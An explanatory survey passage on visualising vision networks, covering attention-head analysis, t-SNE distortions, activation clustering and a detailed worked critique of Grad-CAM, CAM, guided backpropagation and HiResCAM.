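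To study what the heads do, the system keeps the largest 1% of the weights between patches in each attention table, compresses the result with a small neural network and places similar tables close together. Li and colleagues identified 13 patterns. Many heads in early layers follow a fixed rule whatever the image shows, such as making each patch attend to itself or to the neighbour on its left. In a head where patches attend to the patch below, those in the bottom row attend to the CLS token instead. Patterns in later layers depend more on the image. In a photograph of a cat, for example, many patches may attend to the face.

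The system helped explain why the ViT misclassified a photograph of an overskirt, ranking two kinds of fence as the most likely classes. Removing one head in the last layer sharply raised the probability of "overskirt". Li and colleagues then removed only parts of the head's attention table and traced the effect to the weights between the CLS token and the patches. The CLS token's attention map was bright over a fence in the background.

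Researchers dispute whether attention weights alone can explain a prediction, but here removing the head also showed that it affected the outcome. This test is less informative about heads that work together. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant.

### Mapping queries and keys

An attention map shows how a head behaves on a single image. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a head's behaviour across several images by plotting its queries and keys together as points. Queries and keys that lie close together tend to have larger dot products and therefore larger attention weights, so each query should appear near the keys it attends to most.

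The queries and keys often form separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues bring them together with two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They add the same vector to every key, which changes all of a query's dot products by the same amount and so has no effect after softmax. They also multiply every query by a constant and divide every key by it, so the dot products stay the same. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.88. A value of −1 would mean that closer pairs always had larger dot products. This correlation was computed on the full vectors, and drawing them in two dimensions distorts the distances further.

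AttentionViz displays the maps of all 144 heads at once. When Yeh and colleagues gave a ViT artificial colour gradients, one head's map ordered grey patches by brightness and another's ordered coloured patches by hue. In the attention maps, patches likewise attended most to others of the same brightness or colour.

In a head from the first layer, each patch's query nearly overlapped its own key, which suggested that patches attended only to themselves. Yeh and colleagues confirmed this in the attention map. They also found a correlation of 0.94 between the learned matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, so the head had learned to compute both in nearly the same way.

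Each ViT map covers only four or ten images, depending on the patch size, so rarer behaviour may not appear. AttentionViz also leaves out the value vectors, so it shows which tokens attend to each other but not what information passes between them.

### Reading a provisional class from each layer

In *ViT-Explainer*, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) present a website that takes students through a ViT's calculation step by step. One view uses a logit lens, which the team adapted from work on language models. It applies the ViT's classifier to the CLS token after every block instead of only the last, giving provisional class scores at each depth.

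The logit lens can apply the classifier to the CLS token after any block because the token has the same length throughout the network. Ghiasi and colleagues similarly applied the classifier to patch tokens from the final block, varying the token's position instead of its depth. A logit lens chart might show the probability of "dog" rising from 5% after block 6 to 30% after block 12 and 90% after block 24.

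The network may already have detected the dog by block 6 even if the score there is low. Training fitted the classifier to the final CLS token, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a form the classifier can't use. The network doesn't use the provisional scores in its own calculation, since only the final score determines the prediction.

ViT-Explainer simplifies the network so that every attention weight fits on the screen. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid of patches, so with the CLS token each attention table is 10 by 10, compared with 197 by 197 in ViT-B/16. Hernandez and colleagues warn that attention may behave differently at this resolution, and that the model sometimes recognises a dog but gets the breed wrong.

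### How a projection can mislead

ChannelExplorer, AttentionViz and the system by Li and colleagues all offer t-SNE projections, which are two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional points. These maps can't preserve all the original distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes one result, the crowding problem, in which clusters that are separate in the full space overlap on the map. Because of how t-SNE treats distances, a map can also make weak clusters look strong.

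For each point i, t-SNE turns its distances to the other points into weights that sum to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ²)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between points i and j, σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around i, and the sum runs over all points k other than i. The method makes these weights symmetric, then moves the points on the plane until their positions give similar weights.

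The formula has the same form as softmax, so adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. All the points are now almost equally far from each other, but t-SNE still produces the same two clusters.

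Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove a general result in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is (b − a) / b whenever b is larger. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. They prove that for any dataset with clusters, there is another that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but whose average score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's.

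The altered data keep the same order of neighbours, so the map can still group the right points together, but it doesn't show how large the gaps between the groups are. In data with many dimensions, the distances between points are often nearly equal, and small changes to such data can produce very different maps. In one experiment, adding a single point destroyed two clear clusters.

Mislabelled photographs can be hard to spot on a t-SNE map, even when they are outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others, and observe that it often draws distant outliers inside a cluster. A photograph that stands apart on the map is worth checking, but one in the middle of a cluster may also be mislabelled.

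Users can also misread an accurate map. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), practitioners commonly treat the distances between clusters as meaningful, although t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, don't preserve them. Tool builders can make this mistake too. In a figure caption, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues credit t-SNE and UMAP with preserving the distances between classes, but in their main text they attribute this advantage to a different method.

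Repeating the projection is only a partial check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that the clusters in some datasets change from run to run, while other maps stay stable even though they reflect noise. It proposes taking the median of several projections when maps are unstable, and altering the data slightly before each run when they are stable but reflect noise. ChannelExplorer lets users rerun a projection and outlines clusters that it computed before projecting the points. Its similarity matrix doesn't use a projection.

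### Finding clusters without a projection

HOLE computes clusters from the original activation vectors, so a projection can't create or hide them. Athreya and Rosen use a projection to place the points on the screen, but the outlines around the points show the clusters found in the original vectors. The outlines of separate clusters can therefore overlap on the screen.

HOLE's procedure is essentially single-linkage clustering, a long-established method, as Athreya and Rosen acknowledge. One close pair of points is enough to merge two clusters, so a few in-between images can join two large groups. HOLE contributes more through its linked views and comparison of layers than through its clustering method.

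The user also has to choose the distance at which to read off the clusters. HOLE makes this choice with the help of the class labels, using two measures. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity is the share that lie in the largest single piece of their class. HOLE selects the distance that maximises

0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

Athreya and Rosen applied this to a ViT-B/16 with 200 images, 20 from each of ten classes. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in the second-to-last layer and 0.87 in the last. They conclude that the network separates its classes only near the end.

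The scoring rule may make this change look more sudden than it is. If every image forms its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 1/20, for a score of 0.715. A layer that groups images fairly well, with a purity of 0.7 and a homogeneity of 0.6, scores only 0.67, so HOLE would select the separate images and report almost no grouping in that layer. Because the rule also uses the labels, the result shows how well the clusters can match known classes, not what someone would find without labels.

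HOLE can still reveal changes that accuracy hardly reflects. When Athreya and Rosen stored the ViT's weights less precisely to save memory, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, while homogeneity in the second-to-last layer fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They interpret this as hidden damage, but it could also be a mostly harmless rearrangement, since the classifier still separated the classes almost as well.

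### What the user evaluations establish

Athreya and Rosen demonstrate HOLE on trained models, without participants. The other evaluations involve few people. Li and colleagues worked through case studies with seven deep learning researchers, five of whom had helped to set the system's requirements. Yeh and colleagues interviewed five researchers before building AttentionViz. Afterwards they showed the tool and some of their findings to four experts, two of them from the original five.

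Sessions like these can show whether specialists find a tool useful and can expose misunderstandings. One expert who worked with Li and colleagues initially thought that only three heads mattered for a photograph of a macaw, because the system removes heads one at a time. An expert who tried AttentionViz asked about its projections, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" But favourable comments from people who helped to design a system, or who have just seen its best examples, are weak evidence that others would make discoveries with it.

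Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues gave nine graduate students four tasks using 25 photographs from five classes. All nine chose white shark and tiger shark as the pair of classes whose activations overlapped most. Five chose Persian cats as the class that varied most internally, and four chose white sharks. The tasks had no known correct answers, so agreement shows that people read the display the same way, but not that their conclusions about the network were right.

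In the last task, the students selected channels that seemed misleading, and removing them did not change the network's performance. This test was easy to pass, because removing 74% of the same layer's channels in the earlier experiment had almost no effect.

Hernandez and colleagues tested ViT-Explainer with six students, five of whom already knew something about Transformers. The students gave it an average usability score of 90 out of 100 and reported little effort. These ratings measure how easy the website is to use, not whether the students could afterwards explain how a ViT works or predict what one would do.

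A stronger test would be to plant a known fault in a network, such as a reliance on fences, and compare how often people find it with the tool or with simpler methods. None of these user studies included such a comparison.

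## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

To find out why a network labelled a photograph "tiger cat", people more often compute a heatmap for that photograph and class than explore the network's channels or attention heads, which takes time and special software. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the most widely used method for this. It multiplies each feature map by an estimate of how much its channel affects the class's logit, then adds up the results. It builds on earlier work with pixel gradients and on a simpler technique called class activation mapping.

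### Pixel gradients

The most direct approach is to compute a logit's gradient with respect to every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. The size of a pixel's weight then measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image I a linear function approximates its logit S:

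S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w contains the gradients, three per pixel (one for each colour). For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of the three. A pixel with gradients of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.5. The map therefore shows which pixels the logit is sensitive to, but not whether brightening them would raise or lower the logit.

These maps are usually very noisy. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) get much cleaner pictures with guided backpropagation, which changes how the backward pass handles each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. The reconstruction method of Zeiler and Fergus ignores that input and instead blocks negative values in the backward signal. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal if either the input or the signal itself is negative.

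| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from the layer above | Passed on by ordinary backpropagation | Passed on by Zeiler and Fergus | Passed on by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out. It also hardly depends on the class. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) applied the method to VGG-16, using a photograph of a tabby cat as input. VGG-16 is a CNN that ends in several fully connected layers, where every unit combines all the activations of the previous layer. They started the backward pass from the logits of several randomly chosen classes in turn and got almost the same guided map each time.

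Nie and colleagues explain why guided backpropagation maps resemble the input image. In the first layer, the map for each image patch is a weighted sum of the filters that were active on that patch. A filter is active when it resembles the patch to some degree, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive weights. Adding up many such filters gives something close to the patch itself, whichever class the weights came from. Nie and colleagues prove that in a small CNN with random weights and enough filters, the guided map approximates the input image. Because this network is untrained, a recognisable cat in its map doesn't show how it classifies cats.

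Later layers can have little influence on guided maps. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report that these maps stay the same when random numbers replace the last layer's weights, and that several other methods with modified backward rules have similar problems. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes that such methods are inherently insensitive to the top layers, so the theory is not settled.

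Nie and colleagues found that ordinary pixel gradients, by contrast, change greatly with the class but are noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains why they can still share a pattern across classes. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all the gradient maps but none of the predictions, because the differences between logits stay the same. If that function has a large gradient around the animal's outline, the outline appears in the map for every class.

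### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) uses feature maps instead of pixels. It applies to networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet-50. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) derives it by rearranging the formula for the logit.

Let Aₖ(i,j) be the activation of channel k at row i and column j of the last grid, which has Z cells. Let wₖ be the weight that connects channel k to the class we want to explain. Leaving out the constant that many networks add, the logit is

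y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

The network averages each map first and then combines the channels. Since both steps are sums, their order doesn't matter, and we can combine the channels at each position first:

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

M is the class activation map, and its mean is the logit. Each cell of M, divided by Z, is that position's contribution to the logit. If the network adds a constant to the logit, the map omits it because it doesn't belong to any position. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero, which had little or no effect on classification.

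The weights wₖ differ between classes, so the maps do too. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

CAM doesn't work directly on networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 because their fully connected layers mix all channels and positions, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear classifier, then trained the networks further. The VGG network's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The heatmap also explained the modified network rather than the original.

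### Replacing the class weights with gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) estimates each channel's weight from gradients, so the network no longer needs special final layers.

1. Run the image through the network and save the feature maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Choose a class and backpropagate from its logit y to this layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
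3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the maps and set negative values to zero: L(i,j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))
5. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1 and draw them as colours over the photograph.

Grad-CAM requires no retraining and takes one forward pass and part of one backward pass. Step 3 treats the rest of the network as roughly linear and gives each channel the same weight everywhere in the image. Averaging the gradients can cause errors when they differ between positions.

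For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the averaging loses nothing. Raising one activation by a small amount raises its channel's mean by 1/Z of that amount, so the gradient at every cell is wₖ/Z. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also notes that all the gradients on one map are identical in this case. Their average is

αₖ = wₖ / Z

Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. Rescaling removes this constant, so the two heatmaps look identical if both leave out negative values. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives the two sets of weights as equal, but its appendix includes the factor.

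Many later methods keep this general form. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that most differ in how they compute the channel weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the map.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a small network has two channels, and a photograph produces these feature maps:

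A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]

A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

The first channel is active only at the top left, perhaps on a cat's face, and the second only at the bottom right, perhaps on a dog's leg. Average pooling reduces the two channels to 1 and 0.5. If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the "cat" logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Each map has four cells, so the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 at every cell of the first map and −1/4 = −0.25 at every cell of the second. These are also the averages, so the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

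0.5 × A₁ − 0.25 × A₂ = [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]]

The cells add up to the logit, 1.5. The top left cell raised the score for "cat" by 2, and the bottom right cell lowered it by 0.5. CAM gives [[8, 0], [0, −2]], which is four times as large and has a mean of 1.5.

The ReLU then changes the map to [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Its cells now add up to 2, and the bottom-right cell, which held evidence against "cat", looks the same as the empty cells. Rescaling gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

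Many calculations produce this same heatmap. If the second weight were −5 instead of −1, the bottom right would lower the score by 2.5 and the logit would be −0.5, but the heatmap would still be [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. A viewer can't tell from the heatmap whether the evidence for a class outweighed the evidence against it.

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after summing the channels, so positive and negative contributions at the same position offset each other first. If both channels had been active at the top left, that cell would have shown 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A bright cell can therefore contain evidence against the class, as long as the evidence for the class is stronger.

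Selvaraju and colleagues chose the ReLU because negative areas probably belong to other classes in the image. They tested versions of Grad-CAM by drawing boxes around the highlighted areas and comparing them with boxes drawn by people. Without the ReLU, the share of images with a wrong box or class rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This result supports using the ReLU to find objects, but not to explain scores, since evidence against a class also affects its logit.

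The negative areas that the ReLU hides can be large. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, drew Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU for a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species. In every example they showed, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones.

### Which score to explain

Grad-CAM normally starts the backward pass from a class's logit, so the heatmap for "cat" shows which regions of the image support that class. Starting from the class's probability instead shows which regions favour "cat" over the other classes.

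Suppose the only other class in the worked example is "dog", with weights of 2 and 1. Its logit is 2.5, and its map before the ReLU is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]. The logit maps for "cat" and "dog" are both brightest at the top left, but that area adds 2 to both logits, so the difference between the logits comes entirely from the bottom right.

The gradient of a probability p removes such shared evidence. It equals

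p(1 − p) × (gradient of the class's own logit − weighted average of the gradients of the other logits)

where each of the other classes is weighted by its share of the remaining probability. Here the probability of "cat" is 0.27, so p(1 − p) is about 0.2. The map for "cat" before the ReLU is [[0, 0], [0, −0.2]], and the map for "dog" is [[0, 0], [0, 0.2]]. The ReLU leaves the "cat" map completely empty, because nothing in this image favours "cat" over "dog".

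Eriksson and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs of birds. For the two most likely species, the logit maps looked much alike, while the probability maps were almost complementary. The team then blurred each photograph everywhere except in the map's positive areas and measured the probability of one species relative to the other. For the second most likely species, this averaged 0.29 in the original photographs, 0.46 with the logit map and 0.76 with the probability map. The test favours the probability map to some extent, since it measures the contrast between classes that this map is meant to show.

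Researchers disagree about which score to use. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated synthetic images for a class, to keep the focus on that class alone. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that gradients of probabilities best capture an image's effect on a class, since a class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores. A practical disadvantage is that these gradients contain the factor p(1 − p), which makes them tiny when the network is almost certain. At a probability of 0.9999, the factor is about 0.0001.

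In the same 2023 paper, using the logarithm of the probability p made no noticeable difference, with few exceptions. This is expected for Grad-CAM because taking the logarithm divides every gradient by p, and rescaling cancels this out.

Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about images, and asked the model what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

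A heatmap doesn't show how high the chosen class scored. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog that were too small for people to notice but caused VGG-16 to classify it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" was nearly zero, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They present this as robustness, but it also means that someone who saw only the "tiger cat" map would not suspect that the network had made a mistake.

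### Which layer to use, and the coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and location, because its channels respond to objects and their parts while its activations still form a grid. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the highlighted areas matched the object progressively less well in earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between neighbouring layers, except where the grid changed size, where the difference was clear. Maps from the last group of blocks located the cat and the dog in the example image, but maps from earlier groups did not.

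Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer are coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels in VGG-16 and 32 by 32 in ResNet-50. As with feature maps, the smooth contours come from the enlargement, which usually uses bilinear interpolation to give each pixel a weighted average of the nearest four cells. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects. The network missed thin bicycles, which they attribute to the 14 by 14 grid.

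A finer grid can improve localization. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's last layers to enlarge its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The share of ImageNet images on which none of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and a good box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the modified network classified images slightly less well. But they had to retrain the network, so this change doesn't sharpen the heatmap of an existing model. Eshghi and colleagues still listed the coarse grid among Grad-CAM's main limitations in 2026.

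### Guided Grad-CAM

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. The result, called guided Grad-CAM, is bright only where both maps are bright. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, eyes and ears but not the dog beside it.

Guided Grad-CAM could show stripes inside the highlighted area even if the network relied only on the shape of the cat's head, because the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which Nie and colleagues found to be largely a partial copy of the image. Guided Grad-CAM is as class-discriminative as the coarse map, but its sharpness is not evidence about which details mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting this class, which one could test by removing them from the photograph and seeing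 whether the logit falls.

### Reversing the gradient

Selvaraju and colleagues recover the evidence that the ReLU hides by negating every gradient and leaving the other steps unchanged. In the worked example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the weighted sum becomes [[−2, 0], [0, 0.5]]. After the ReLU, only the 0.5 at the bottom right remains. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the reversed "cat" map may therefore highlight the dog.

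Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a second heatmap from the same image and activations as the ordinary one. The Grad-CAM paper calls this a counterfactual explanation, and says that removing what is in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident about the chosen class. The method doesn't test that claim, which would require changing the image and running the network again.

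In the worked example, setting the 2 in the second feature map to zero raises the "cat" logit from 1.5 to 2, as predicted. Erasing the dog's leg from the photograph may not have the same effect. It could also alter the first channel, because each cell responds to a large part of the image, and whatever replaces the leg may activate other channels. In a network with several layers after the feature maps, even removing an activation can have a different effect from the one the gradient suggests. The reversed map is therefore best read as a guess about where the evidence against a class lies.

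### The results reported in 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues supported Grad-CAM with three technical tests and studies with human participants. The tests helped establish the method, but they measure different things, and only one compares the heatmap with the network's behaviour.

The localisation test uses ImageNet photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. The software keeps the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and draws a box around the largest connected area. An answer is correct only if the network predicts the right class and the box overlaps enough with the human-drawn one. "Top-1" results use only the network's best guess, and "top-5" results use its five best.

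| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM on the top-1 measure and slightly worse on the top-5 measure. Its top-1 advantage comes from classification, because CAM needed the modified network, which chose the wrong class more often. Grad-CAM found a correct box for 43.49% of all images, compared with 42.80% for CAM. Among the images that each method's network classified correctly, the figures were 62.5% for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM. Grad-CAM could therefore locate objects about as well as CAM without changing the network, but these results don't show that its maps were more accurate.

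Localisation is also a weak test of whether a map is class-discriminative, since most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the guided backpropagation rule to compute Grad-CAM's gradients, the maps became less class-discriminative, yet the localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%.

The pointing game checks only whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the class in question, which counts as a hit. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to cover classes the network wrongly predicted. For each of the network's five most likely classes, a method could reject the class if the maximum of that class's heatmap was below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, a method from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016)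 that sends a pair of contrasting signals back through the network. The comparison did not include CAM.

The 70.58% score therefore reflects both how well Grad-CAM points at objects and how well it detects that they are absent. Detecting absence depends on the map's original values, which a normal heatmap no longer shows after rescaling. The pointing game and the localisation test both compare the map with human labels, so neither measures faithfulness.

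For the third test, Selvaraju and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between Grad-CAM heatmaps and occlusion maps. An occlusion map shows how much the class's score falls when a square covers each part of the image, as in Zeiler and Fergus's experiments. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the parts of the image in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with labelled objects, the average correlation was 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods.

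These figures can be used to rank the methods tested, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. At that level, one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If Grad-CAM marks one region as more important than another, that is therefore a poor guide to which region would lower the score more when covered.

Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The ReLU sets many cells to zero, so Grad-CAM can't rank them, while an occlusion map also shows where covering the image raises the score. Occlusion maps also depend on the size of the covering square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. The low correlation of 0.254 therefore doesn't settle whether Grad-CAM describes the network correctly.

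## Where Grad-CAM misleads and how later methods correct it

The comparison with occlusion maps did not settle whether a Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used, as people often say it does. A clearer test uses a classifier simple enough that we can work out by hand which parts affected its output.

### Three models with the same heatmap

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one channel with two cells, left and right, each with an activation of 3. The classifier multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's weight and adds the results. Three models differ only in these two weights.

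| Weights (left, right) | Logit | Average gradient | Grad-CAM map | Gradient × activation in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 1 | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| (3, −1) | 9 − 3 = 6 | 1 | (3, 3) | (9, −3) |

With weights of (2, 0), the right cell has no effect on the logit, and with weights of (3, −1), activation there lowers it. Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally in all three models because it averages the gradients over the feature map before multiplying, and the average is always 1.

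The last column shows what happens without the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose this as a replacement. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

H(i,j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

It needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM. The usual ReLU and rescaling remove some of the information it recovers, since they turn both (6, 0) and (9, −3) into (1, 0).

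### What the proof covers

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. Such a network computes the logit as

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j) + b

with a separate weight for every channel and position. The gradient with respect to an activation is simply its weight, so HiResCAM's products are the very terms that the network adds up. H(i,j) collects the terms for one position, and all the cells plus the constant b give the logit. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(i,j) with its average over the map, a number that appears nowhere in the network's calculation.

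Averaging the gradients loses nothing in networks with average pooling before the final layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. At the end of these networks, for example in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM and HiResCAM.

Neither method has a guarantee for AlexNet and VGG-16, which end in several fully connected layers, or for any network when the heatmap comes from an earlier layer. For example, two layers with a ReLU between them can compute the larger of two activations, as in the two-dog example from the first section. HiResCAM would then assign the whole logit to the larger activation, even when the other is nearly as large.

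Even where the proof applies, evidence for and against the class at the same position can cancel out and leave a cell dark.

### How much the two maps differ

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, leaving out average pooling because it would have made the two methods' maps identical. They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes across classes and networks. HiResCAM's was always 0, as the proof guarantees.

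Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without being told which was which. Five workers judged each pair. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother in all 20 and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM one in 14%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped more with human outlines of the objects, with an average IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant.

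In these networks, Grad-CAM's map was less faithful but looked more plausible, probably because a classifier often relies on one distinctive part of an object while the channels involved are active over more of it. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so the highlight spreads over the rest of the object, and someone choosing between the methods by eye would usually pick Grad-CAM.

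The spreading can also make a sound model look faulty. In examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

### A network that can't see part of the image

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests Grad-CAM on networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Any highlight in that part must be wrong, regardless of how one judges explanations.

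A theorem about an untrained network shows that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the classifier can't use. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. All its weights are random, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. The lower bound on this expected value rises with the brightness of the image patch and the number of filters.

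Grad-CAM's own ReLU produces much of this effect. The random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum averages zero before the ReLU. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM ensures a zero where there should be one, but it doesn't show how bright the error would be in a trained network.

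For that, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet.

1. They removed the last max pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells.
2. They set to zero all weights from the bottom nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer, and kept them at zero throughout training.
3. They traced the receptive fields of the remaining cells back to the pixels. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence any prediction.

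The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the mask. The team then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden strip. One set joins pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the other contains generated pictures of one animal stacked on another.

To measure the error, they squared the heatmap's values, added them up and took the square root, once for the strip and once for the whole image. The score is the strip's result as a percentage of the whole image's. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated pictures. It therefore emphasized the hidden animal less than an even heatmap would have, but a viewer could still conclude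 that the network had used both animals.

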